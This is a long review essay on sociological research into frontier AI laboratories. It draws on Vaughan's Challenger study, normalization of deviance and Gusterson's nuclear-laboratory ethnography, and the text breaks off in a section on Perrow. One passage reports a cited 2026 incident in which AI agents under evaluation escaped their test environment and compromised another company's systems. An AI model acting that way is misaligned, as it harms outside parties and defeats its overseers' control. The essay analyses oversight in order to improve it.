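# Social Research on AI Laboratories and the AI Safety Community, and Its Value for Reducing Catastrophic Risk

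## What it means to study AI laboratories as a source of risk

A handful of companies, called frontier laboratories, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each decides, within the limits of the law, when a new model is safe enough to use or sell. A small number of sociologists, anthropologists and policy researchers study how these companies, their safety teams and the wider community of AI safety researchers make such judgements. They interview staff, read documents and are occasionally allowed to observe the work.

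Much of the interest in this work comes from concern about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, or lasting loss of human control over events. The work belongs to sociotechnical research, which treats a technology and the people and organisations around it as one system. The question is whether knowing how developers make safety and release decisions would lower the chance of catastrophe more than other work sociotechnical researchers could do.

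A "yes" needs at least three claims to hold:

1. What the companies do affects the level of catastrophic risk.
2. Studying what they do can change it.
3. Social researchers are well placed to do the studying.

Company behaviour matters most where nobody else sets the limits. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in aviation, a US government agency sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies apply their own thresholds. At some, a model that crosses a threshold should not be released, while at others it triggers a further layer of safeguards, so two companies could respond differently to the same test result. But the risk may depend mostly on factors that no internal process affects, such as how hard very capable models turn out to be to control or how hard rivals push one another, in which case improving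 how a company makes release decisions would do little to reduce it.

Research can also be correct without changing anything. Spaceflight offers a hopeful precedent. The sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote a long book about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *NASA Revisited*, she recalls that NASA sought her advice on reorganising itself after the Columbia accident of 2003, which killed a second crew seven years after her book was published.

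On whether social researchers are the right people to study AI laboratories, *Field Theory* (2026), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, says that social science can place apparently unprecedented things in historical context and trace connections across scales. Both abilities would be useful inside a company. The essay also says that social science pays attention to the people most affected by technological change, which leads research beyond the company to users and the public.

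Social scientists can also do useful work outside the laboratories. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about "human research", meaning the collection of data directly from people. Experts across disciplines agreed that the field needs more evidence of how AI affects people. Recent experiments have studied, for example, emotional reliance on AI systems and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some of the neglected work bears directly on catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies' own tests often under-investigate how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, such as mount a cyberattack, and that tests with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon. A social scientist who can run such a trial could spend a year on it instead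 of observing meetings at OpenAI. Even if all three claims hold, the trial could be the better choice, because it might reduce the risk by more.

### From training to release

In outline, a model goes through training, tests for dangerous abilities, a recommendation from some safety body, a decision by the leadership, and then release or internal use. The details differ between companies, and companies repeat steps in practice because risk management standards call for a fresh assessment after each new safeguard. Published reports cover only parts of this process, and an observer inside the company would see other parts.

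During training, a model learns from very large amounts of data, and a company can reduce risk at this stage by filtering out material on, say, biological weapons. Filtering costs money, is error-prone and can degrade the dataset, so somebody has to decide how much to do. The company may report that it filtered its data, but an observer inside the company could learn who wanted more filtering, which argument the company accepted, and what the deadline was. The pace of work is also hard to judge from outside. In TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic describe development pushes that last for weeks, with more than 90 hours of work a week. Someone would have to be there to find out whether people that tired skip checks.

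Laboratories then test whether the model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. These tests measure what the model can do, which Ziosi and colleagues distinguish from the risk it poses. The results depend on small choices. Testers can underestimate a model if they give it fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have, and rewording a prompt slightly can change the score. Companies publish too little detail about these choices for outsiders to compare results with much confidence. A score alone also doesn't show how many versions of the test the team ran, how many days it had, or what people did when a result came out badly.

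Outside testers are not always independent of the developer. According to research that Ziosi and colleagues review, developers in early AI audits often chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results.

Somebody then has to turn the results into advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the companies' published safety policies, quotes one policy under which research or product teams review the "residual risk", the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A multidisciplinary group of reviewers joins them where needed. Suppose one reviewer thinks the safeguards would fail against a determined attacker and four disagree. The report to the leadership might record a split, a consensus or just a rating, and the public version will probably contain less. An observer could follow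 the objection, note where it was left out, and ask whether anyone had decided to leave it out.

Under the same policy, a leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards, or approves the model for release. The assessment describes the process as comprehensive but recommends more detail on who decides and when. Companies' frameworks also tend to treat risks one at a time, and they often don't specify how to combine them or whether one unacceptable risk is enough to reject the model. Leaders still have to make a single decision. An observer would hear what they considered and whether a competitor's launch date came up.

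Some companies also write safety cases for particular risks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. It records reasons, but it may not show which of them persuaded anyone, or whether the company's leaders had already decided before they read it.

After approval, a company may release a system gradually, give access only to selected users, or not release it publicly at all. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about external releases. Some researchers they cite suspect that companies largely lack internal governance for this step.

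Internal use of AI is now substantial. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study the company published about its own workforce, found that by August interactive AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An observer could find out what staff read and what they accept without reading, and whether they began using a new model before or after the tests for dangerous abilities.

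Observers miss things as well. People may behave better with a sociologist in the room, or move the awkward conversation to a private chat.

### Ways of finding out

Ethnographers study a group by spending long periods with it, watching what people do as well as asking what they think. The anthropologist Nader (2011) writes in *Ethnography as theory* that ethnography is "never mere description", because any way of describing people rests on a theory of what to describe and how. Diana Forsythe, for instance, did fieldwork among the builders of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that applied hand-written rules, and asked what they were doing when they said they were doing AI. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, said in an interview for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that this is still the most relevant question.

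Historical ethnography is the nearest substitute for direct observation when a researcher arrives too late to watch. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, defines it as working out a group's structure and culture from documents written before an event, to understand how people made sense of things at the time. For the Challenger study, Vaughan used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. This material was available because a presidential commission had the power to demand it, and Vaughan doubts that the research could have happened otherwise. The method tends to depend on records that are released only after a disaster, or at least under a legal order.

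An interview study is much easier to arrange. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers spoke with each participant for 40 to 60 minutes about deployment decisions and the future of AI research. The participants included eleven current or former research scientists at frontier companies. Interviews record people's accounts of what they do, which leave out what they forget or have agreed to keep confidential.

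All these methods can reveal what the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina calls an epistemic culture, the practices and shared assumptions a community uses to decide what counts as knowledge. In *Epistemic Cultures*, Knorr Cetina (1999) compared high energy physicists with molecular biologists, two groups of excellent scientists who establish facts in different ways. Studies of epistemic cultures focus on the "machineries" that produce knowledge, as Kruse and Silvast explain in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*. These are the instruments, approaches and whole methodologies of a field, and different ones would have produced different knowledge.

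Applied to AI, Knorr Cetina's concept suggests that a company that settles arguments with benchmark scores will learn different things about its model from one that lets an experienced tester's unease delay a release. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed complained of an "obsession with a single metric", and many of the technically trained interviewees made similar criticisms. Ahmed and colleagues have since applied the concept to the AI safety community itself.

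"Studying up" means studying people who hold power over others. Laura Nader used the phrase in 1972 to urge anthropologists to do this, because they had mostly studied poor and colonised people. A researcher studies up by interviewing the executive who sets a model's release date, and down by interviewing the low-paid workers who label its training data. The obvious problem with studying up is access, since the executive has lawyers and a press office and doesn't need to grant the interview.

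### Who does this work

University groups do much of this research, mostly from outside the laboratories. Ziosi's large team includes researchers at Oxford, MIT and Stanford and works from published literature. Bo's group, at Toronto and McGill, recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and only one of its 17 interviewees worked in industry. Its survey respondents named lack of time, funding and access to participants as the main barriers to research with people. Technical researchers tended to value such research less than their colleagues did and to collaborate less across disciplines, which may make laboratories that employ many of them less likely to act on a sociologist's findings.

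Researchers at Data & Society, an independent research institute in New York, also do this work. Jenna Burrell, an affiliate, and Jacob Metcalf, who directs its programme on AI in practice, edited *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), the April 2024 issue of the online journal First Monday, which included Ahmed's study of the safety community. Burrell told Hendrix that papers about power in AI, including one of her own, had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf added that earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from explicitly discussing power or sounding negative about the community. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can print.

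If they are right, outsiders are needed to write what insiders cannot. But the contributors reviewed one another's papers, and in the same interview Metcalf called the utopian vision behind much of the industry "in some ways a very anti-human idea". A company that reads this may be more reluctant to give other sociologists access.

The companies' own researchers don't have this problem with access. Wilmers and colleagues could compare the hours of Anthropic's agents with those of its employees and track the same people's output over time, which no outsider could do without the company's help. But they studied hiring and productivity, and a company that studies itself also chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish.

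Former employees sometimes supply information that neither group can. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes several months in a junior role in 2022 and 2023. Vendrov cites the "paucity of public information" about the laboratories' inner workings as a reason for publishing. Vendrov wrote down very little at the time, reconstructed the dialogue from memory, and favoured emotionally intense moments, partly because sharing them did not violate the spirit of the confidentiality agreements.

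## The Challenger launch decision and its use as a model for AI companies

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its two booster rockets. The seals in one joint failed, and hot gas burned through the wall of the booster.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in June 1986 that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted the risk of flying with it. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had argued against flying in the cold. According to the commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers still objected.

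*Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident ever since. In the popular version, managers under schedule pressure knowingly risked the crew's lives. Vaughan believed something like this when she began her research in 1986. By the time she published *The Challenger Launch Decision* ten years later, she had concluded that people who were following the rules had made a terrible mistake.

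### From misconduct to mistake

Vaughan had been looking for a case of misconduct in a large organisation that did not seek profit. Her earlier theory held that competition and scarcity push organisations to break rules, that their structure gives people the opportunity, and that regulators fail to stop them. Challenger seemed to fit. She picked the three most controversial rule violations in the commission's report and checked them against NASA's own procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that NASA's rules allowed all three.

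Outsiders had misread much of the record in the same way. After heavy O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, which called for an extra review. The booster project manager waived the constraint before each remaining flight that year. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had completed the review. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared the flights to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on the charts for other parts of the shuttle. She then found a NASA document from before the first launch that required engineers to decide, each time, whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable. The words "acceptable risk" showed that engineers had made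 that decision.

Even the famous warnings seem less alarming when read in the archive. The commission reported that Leon Ray, a NASA technician, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977, but his memo said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. It listed alternatives, and Ray later joined the team that carried them out. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned of "catastrophe", but this was also NASA's official label for the worst consequence of a part failing, and it applied to more than 700 parts. To convey real worry, people at NASA talked about having "a bad day".

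The commission had three months, so its staff did most of the interviewing and gave the commissioners summaries. It searched the documents by keyword. It called only seven of the 15 working engineers in the discussion the night before the launch to testify, the seven who had opposed launching. Vaughan, who had years, read interviews with many people who had never testified in public and used the Freedom of Information Act to get the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch. She waited until 1992 to interview the five key NASA managers, by which time she knew enough to ask questions that the commission hadn't.

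Vaughan usually sorted interview statements by topic, but here that would have separated each statement from what the speaker knew at the time. Instead, she went through the booster decisions in date order from 1977, comparing what people said after the accident with what they had written and signed before it.

### How the damage became acceptable

Vaughan found a five-step sequence that repeated launch after launch. Engineers found unexpected O-ring damage after a flight, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and then the shuttle flew again and returned safely. The first of these decisions set a numerical standard for how much damage the joint could take, and the next successful flight made that standard a precedent. When worse damage appeared, the engineers started from the precedent, and over the years they accepted more and more damage.

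The Challenger launch decision is an example of the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. Managers and engineers did this together. The engineers who opposed the launch had drawn up the charts that justified the earlier flights.

Vaughan explains the process with three linked causes. Later writers have split them into four, which are easier to follow one at a time.

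Production pressure came first. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle programme, and the agency sped up its launch schedule to secure further funding. This pressure affected which problems people thought were serious, but rarely took the form of an order to ignore a danger. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because a booster that sank was expensive. "On the joints," he said, "we were just eroding O-rings." Redesigning the joint would also have taken money and time, so anyone who proposed it had to show that the existing joint was unsafe. Nobody had, and the permanent fix was repeatedly delayed.

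Meanwhile, the shuttle's safe returns gave false assurance. Engineers would see damage, make a repair and then see several clean flights, so the repair seemed to have worked. But a safe return shows only that the joint held under that day's conditions. It is weak evidence of how close the joint came to failing, and weaker evidence of how it would perform on a much colder day.

Structural secrecy kept anyone higher up from seeing the pattern. Before each launch, NASA held a four-level review that was open to all and deliberately adversarial. At the lowest level, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued all day. By the top level, they had two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had dropped out without anyone having to hide it. When the commission asked William Lucas, head of the Marshall center, why he had not told the top launch officials about Thiokol's worries,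 he answered that the "reporting chain" did not require it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (1986).

Independent oversight could have broken the pattern, but it was weak. Outside safety panels inspected infrequently and relied on NASA's engineers to point out serious problems, so they didn't hear about problems the engineers had already accepted. NASA's own safety staff were hardly involved either. The commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion the day before the launch.

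Vaughan argues that none of these causes was enough alone. Pressure gave people a reason to keep flying, and the safe returns let them do it in good conscience. The reviewers who should have questioned this received a tidy summary written by those same people.

### The night before the launch

Thirty-four people at three sites joined the teleconference on 27 January. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, a figure they took from earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025) gives the temperature at liftoff as 36°F.

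NASA's managers attacked the argument. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains one weakness in it: O-rings had also been damaged on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately. During that break, a senior executive told Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, who had opposed the launch, to put on his "management hat". According to the Online Ethics Center, Lund reversed his position under pressure from both NASA and his own company. Thiokol then recommended launching.

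Vaughan reconstructed the evening from the transcripts and found that the group had followed its old routine and accepted one more anomaly, this time the temperature. NASA expected objections to be backed by numbers. The engineers had a real worry about the cold but too little data to meet that standard, and they deferred to rank when they lost the argument. One later told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure". People at each site knew only what had happened in their own room and what they heard over the phone line. Neither NASA nor Thiokol brought them together afterwards, and many learned the full story from Vaughan's draft.

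She therefore rejects the idea that managers knowingly gambled, which would mean they believed the joint was likely to fail and launched anyway. The record shows years of agreement that the joint was safe enough. It also shows that objections could work, because the same booster engineers had earlier caused a two-month delay.

### Objections to Vaughan's account

Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. They corrected small errors of fact, and only Boisjoly objected to the argument. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had fought the launch harder than anyone, and he felt that her explanation left him no capacity to act.

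The sociologist Charles Perrow argued similarly in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's emphasis on culture obscures the use of power. In his view, engineers saw the danger and were overruled by people with more authority. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also stress that a few engineers warned repeatedly and that pressure at NASA and Thiokol kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Vaughan's explanation is most convincing for the years from 1977 to 1985, when nearly everyone agreed, and less convincing for the private conversation at Thiokol in which an executive asked an engineer to stop thinking like an engineer.

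Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, offered a simpler explanation, that the engineers had evidence that cold was dangerous but presented it badly. If Tufte is right, a better chart might have saved the crew. Vaughan's account doesn't exclude this, but it would lead a company to change who reviews its engineers' graphs, whereas Tufte's would lead it to train the engineers to draw them.

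A harder problem is that the theory explains how an organisation can come to accept a danger but doesn't predict which dangers it will accept. Investigators of the later Columbia accident told Vaughan about other technical faults in the same period that NASA had not normalised. NASA had stopped launches to fix them, despite having the same budget and hierarchy. A study that starts from a disaster also can't show how often similar organisations accept such dangers without a disaster, or correct themselves in time. Vaughan went on to study air traffic control, a system that mostly gets things right, which Vaughan (2024) describes as her "negative case". This helps address the problem, but it provides only one comparison.

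Vaughan dismissed the idea that a macho culture drove the launch, since NASA delayed launches so often. But she has also acknowledged a gap in her research, which is that she never interviewed women who worked at NASA.

### When NASA listened

Vaughan ended her book by warning that budget pressure had returned and another accident could follow. The book came out on the tenth anniversary of the disaster and got a great deal of press. Current and former NASA engineers wrote to tell her that she had understood the agency. NASA officials did not respond, and Vaughan said in 2003 that the agency had never called her. Other organisations that worried about risk did contact her, and a safety programme for nuclear submarines used the book.

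By then NASA had lost a second shuttle. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. Engineers asked for satellite images to check the damage, and managers refused. Foam had hit the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had come to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. The shuttle programme manager later said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it." Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February.

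Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, read Vaughan's book within two weeks of the accident and recommended it to colleagues. Vaughan testified in April, began commenting on drafts, and then joined the staff. Gehman doubted that NASA's history could count as a cause of the accident and called it "a scene setter". Vaughan wrote a trial chapter that traced both accidents to political and budget decisions, and Gehman accepted it. The final report gave organisational causes the same weight as the foam. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, counted 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the next flight.

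Columbia is only partly an independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because the investigators organised their evidence with her concepts and she helped write their conclusions. But the evidence could have contradicted her theory. In April she told the investigators that they had no evidence yet that schedule pressure had directly affected the decisions about the foam. An investigator in the field later found some.

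Vaughan gives several reasons why this board was receptive. Six of its seven original members were directors of safety, so they were used to looking beyond broken hardware. Gehman extended the deadline by almost two months, which gave the board time to see NASA's culture firsthand. The press and Congress were paying attention, so NASA could not easily ignore the result.

NASA itself was slower. After Vaughan's testimony, an associate administrator spent two hours on the phone denying any similarity between the accidents, though he later admitted he had been wrong. After a reporter asked about Vaughan's contact with NASA's leaders, the agency invited her to dinner with them. She proposed there that NASA place ethnographers throughout the agency and replace them every year, before they absorbed its assumptions. The manager of the International Space Station programme liked the idea, and together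 they planned a study. Then headquarters advertised for an agency-wide study of culture, gave applicants about a month over the holidays to respond, and asked for data on cultural change within six months. The station manager feared that the two studies might conflict and dropped the ethnography. Vaughan reflects that once the report was out and media attention had ended, she had no way to influence what NASA did.

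Vaughan's research changed an official investigation much more than it changed NASA. It had an effect when people with the power to demand changes needed an explanation quickly and hers was already in print. This suggests that researchers should study AI companies before any accident, and write for regulators and boards as well as for the companies. But NASA lost Columbia seven years after her book came out, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes such research will prevent the first disaster. Most of this account comes from Vaughan, who had an obvious interest in it, although much of what she reports to her own credit happened in public.

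### The same mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that frontier laboratories are vulnerable to the same process, however capable their models become. They draw on a wider literature, including the political scientist Scott Sagan's work on nuclear weapons accidents, and compare Challenger with two other disasters.

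The first is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators could not work out what was happening inside the reactor because their instruments gave contradictory readings. They had become used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them, so information never reached people who could have acted on it.

The other is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. During development, it gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator, whose managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing pointed to the system's good record on a military tanker, although it worked differently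 on the 737 MAX. NASA had reasoned similarly about its O-rings.

Of the four mechanisms, weak oversight carries over most clearly to AI companies, which write their own safety policies, run many of the tests and decide what the results mean. Barkett and colleagues liken this to Boeing's self-certification. They add that expertise accumulates inside the companies, so outsiders find it harder each year to check the work.

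False assurance also seems a close fit. A company releases a model, nothing terrible happens, and the company treats that as a reason to release the next one. But the next model is more capable, much as Challenger's last launch took place in colder weather than earlier ones. Near misses are the best place to look for normalization at AI companies. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and compromised another company's live systems. A single incident shows only that containment failed. If OpenAI came to find later escapes less alarming and began recording them as expected behaviour, that would resemble NASA's treatment of O-ring damage.

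The evidence on production pressure is thinner. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies as it did at NASA, so that people who urge caution must now make the case for delay. That may well be true, but the works they cite for it include a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race, neither of which could have drawn on observations of present-day release decisions. The companies obviously compete, but research is needed to find out whether competition changes what a review group will accept.

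The main evidence offered for structural secrecy is that safety researchers have resigned and publicly accused their companies of putting products first. This is worrying, but it fits Vaughan's concept poorly. At NASA, until the night before the launch, nearly everyone knew about the damage and agreed that it was acceptable. Researchers who resign in protest have noticed a problem and think their leaders are wrong about it. Their complaints fit Perrow's account of Challenger better, in which people with power overrule people with knowledge. Better reporting lines help when leaders don't know about a risk, but if leaders know and proceed anyway, someone else needs the authority to stop them.

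The word "deviance" is hard to apply to AI companies because it implies a standard to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues describe a practice that violates safety norms until people redefine it as normal. O-ring erosion was at least an unexpected departure from how the joint should have performed, but AI has few mature standards, and as they point out, whatever the industry does tends to become the baseline. A researcher can still compare a company with its own past, by asking whether behaviour that would have delayed a release two years ago is now only mentioned in a report. Checking only for broken rules would not be enough, because an auditor who did that at NASA in 1985 would have found the waivers signed and the reviews complete.

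### Whether a company can install a safety culture

Barkett and colleagues recommend safety teams with the authority to halt a release, written answers to every formal objection, and new evidence of safety for each new model. They also recommend teaching staff about normalization of deviance and making the idea part of company culture.

Kroll and colleagues are wary of that last step. The title of their paper plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car safety, and on AUC, a common measure of model performance. They argue that good scores on separate components cannot establish the safety of a whole system that includes the people and incentives around the model. One of their examples from outside spaceflight is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in a test that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions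 in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later.

Kroll and colleagues warn that engineers often treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. A culture can make it legitimate for a junior employee to object, but the objection succeeds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss. Appointing an official critic may achieve little for the same reason. In experiments, an assigned devil's advocate has limited effect when the rest of the group regards the dissent as a formality. Kroll and colleagues cite one study in which a sociologist was particularly valuable as a critic, which is encouraging for social researchers, but they think any critic needs independence, information and some influence over the decision.

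Their most useful example comes from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large websites running often work with an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. If a service exceeds it, they delay new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but they have to explain themselves afterwards. The budget works because leaders commit to it before they know which product it will delay. An AI company could set limits for dangerous behaviour in the same way, but keeping to them would be harder. When a website goes down, users notice at once and the company loses money, so it has its own reasons to keep to the budget. A small increase in the chance of a catastrophe has no such immediate effect.

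Kroll and colleagues reject questions about disaster "from AI" itself and regard the focus on apocalyptic scenarios as a distraction from harms in existing systems. Their lessons about organisations could still apply to catastrophic risk, though they do not make that argument.

### Where the analogy is weakest

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument, the most basic being that the full record of drift exists only after a failure. A commission forced NASA to hand over its files, but none has done the same with a frontier laboratory, and after a large enough AI disaster there might be no useful inquiry. Researchers studying AI companies therefore have to work with less evidence than Vaughan had, or get access while nothing appears to be wrong.

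Even with access, the evidence may be ambiguous. A company that relaxes a safety rule may be drifting, or it may have learned that the rule was pointless. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether policy revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' moves. Drifting and learning are harder to separate than they allow, because NASA's engineers were doing both. They studied each damaged joint and made repairs that seemed to work, but they also used what they learned to justify further flights, and a researcher at NASA in 1984 might have judged their work favorably.

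AI failures are also harder to interpret. NASA could recover a booster from the sea and measure how much of an O-ring had eroded. There is no comparable way to measure how close a model came to doing something disastrous, and people may disagree about whether its behaviour was abnormal. Barkett and colleagues think this makes drift more likely, since people can't correct problems they don't see. However, engineers can run the same model thousands of times under varied conditions, which NASA could never do with a launch, so a company that wants to investigate an anomaly has better tools than NASA had.

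Finally, AI companies know much more about this kind of risk than NASA did, which is the best reason to expect a different outcome. They employ safety teams and publish research on how their systems might fail, and some of their staff have presumably read Vaughan. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does little while the incentives and reporting lines stay the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The loss of Columbia is some evidence for their view, because NASA launched it after the commission's report, Vaughan's book and 17 years of reforms that it believed had dealt with the problem.

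## What sociologists learned from nuclear and biological weapons programmes

Researchers who study weapons programmes have usually had less evidence than Vaughan had for the Challenger launch, because the people they study work at restricted sites and are not allowed to discuss much of what they do. AI laboratories are also secretive, though less so. Like weapons laboratories, they employ highly trained people who build something dangerous and often believe this makes the world safer. The weapons studies are therefore probably the best guide to what social researchers can learn about such people and whether anyone in authority will act on the findings.

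### An anthropologist in Livermore

In the early 1980s Hugh Gusterson worked in San Francisco for the nuclear freeze, a campaign to halt the arms race. The campaign sent him to a high school to debate a designer from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. He was shocked to find that he liked the man. Gusterson had gone to Stanford to study African anthropology, but dropped that plan and moved to the town of Livermore in 1987. His book about the laboratory, *Nuclear Rites*, came out in 1996.

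Gusterson gained access through an undergraduate whose father designed weapons. He told the journalist Claudia Dreifus, for *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (2002), that he drove over one evening to ask the father whether the research was feasible. The man asked if he had brought a notebook, then talked about his life for three hours. Gusterson asked everyone he interviewed for more names. He also did what he called "deep hanging out". He shared houses with laboratory staff, ate in the cafeteria and, as he told Caldicott, a physician who campaigns against nuclear weapons, went to church every Sunday and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams. He says the fieldwork lasted two years, while a review in MIT Technology Review, *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), gives two and a half. As a foreigner, he had expected a very hard time at a top secret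 site, but people accepted him. He always told them who he was and what he was doing.

Many of the scientists Gusterson met were liberals, and some had protested against the Vietnam War. He had expected conservatives who feared communism, and he met some of those too. About three-quarters of those he interviewed were active Christians. One told him that working on conventional weapons would be immoral because armies use them, whereas nobody would ever use a nuclear weapon. Some employees had thought much less about the ethics of their work. An administrator who had quit had the impression that most people took the job because they needed work and the pay was good, according to a passage from the book reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation.

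The most useful part of the research concerns nuclear tests. Other sites manufactured the weapons, so Livermore's main product was the test. Designers competed for a place on the test schedule, and young designers were apprentices until they got a test. Preparation could take 18 months, with 70- or 80-hour weeks towards the end. In an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, Gusterson writes that the laboratory was testing people as much as weapons, because a designer's standing depended on the results.

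Tests also made designers feel safe. A designer predicted what the weapon would do, saw the prediction come true, and concluded, in Gusterson's words to Dreifus, "I'm in control of this." According to the MIT Technology Review article, this sense of mastery then spread to the political and military setting in which governments would hold the weapons. A successful test shows that a device works as its designer expected, but it is very little evidence about whether deterrence will hold in a crisis. An ethnographer at an AI company could study whether staff similarly move from seeing a model behave as predicted in an evaluation to believing that the company can control its models in general.

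Secrecy made such beliefs harder to challenge. Yee (1998), reviewing *Nuclear Rites*, notes that Gusterson treats getting a security clearance as another rite of passage. Scientists learned to watch their own behaviour, for instance by staying away from peace activists' meetings, and they couldn't discuss their work at home. One wife found out what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

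During Gusterson's fieldwork, Livermore's official position was that the country had to keep testing nuclear weapons to be sure that ageing ones still worked. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only person at the laboratory who disagreed in public. After the Cold War ended, President Bush reluctantly signed a moratorium in 1992 that still allowed up to 15 tests. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited the laboratories' directors to make the case to her for those tests, and also invited Kidder and two other physicists who wanted a ban. Gusterson later interviewed ten people who attended. Their accounts differ, but all agree that the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories got the same resources as before.

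The programme that replaced nuclear testing began at $4.5 billion a year and paid for supercomputers and a giant laser. Within a decade, Livermore's managers went from insisting that tests were essential to insisting that they weren't, and most of the staff came to agree. It is hard to tell how much of this change was due to learning and how much to money. The new machines did produce evidence about how the weapons behave, but the laboratories were offered the money before anyone had built them. If AI companies say that some kind of safety evidence is sufficient or essential, researchers should ask what the companies said when their budgets depended on a different answer.

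Gusterson's views shifted too. He arrived with bad dreams about nuclear war and lost them as he absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb. He thinks an anthropologist who comes back unchanged hasn't done the fieldwork properly. The reviewer for MIT Technology Review, who had written a book about a nuclear site, thought Gusterson's sympathy for the designers made the book possible but complained that he declined to judge whether they were right. Both reactions matter for anyone planning to spend two years with the staff of an AI company. Vaughan wanted NASA to replace its ethnographers every year to guard against a similar shift.

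There is no evidence that Livermore or the government changed any practice because of *Nuclear Rites*. Testing had ended before the book came out, and Gusterson's account of how it ended is about Congress, O'Leary and the physicists.

### Whether careful organisations can avoid accidents

Gusterson studied why weapons scientists felt in control. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, studied whether the organisations that handled the finished weapons were actually in control, and used his findings to test two theories of accidents.

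Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984, after the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it, and in that sense the accident is "normal". In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part spreads before anyone has time to stop it. An extra safety device may not help, because it adds complexity.

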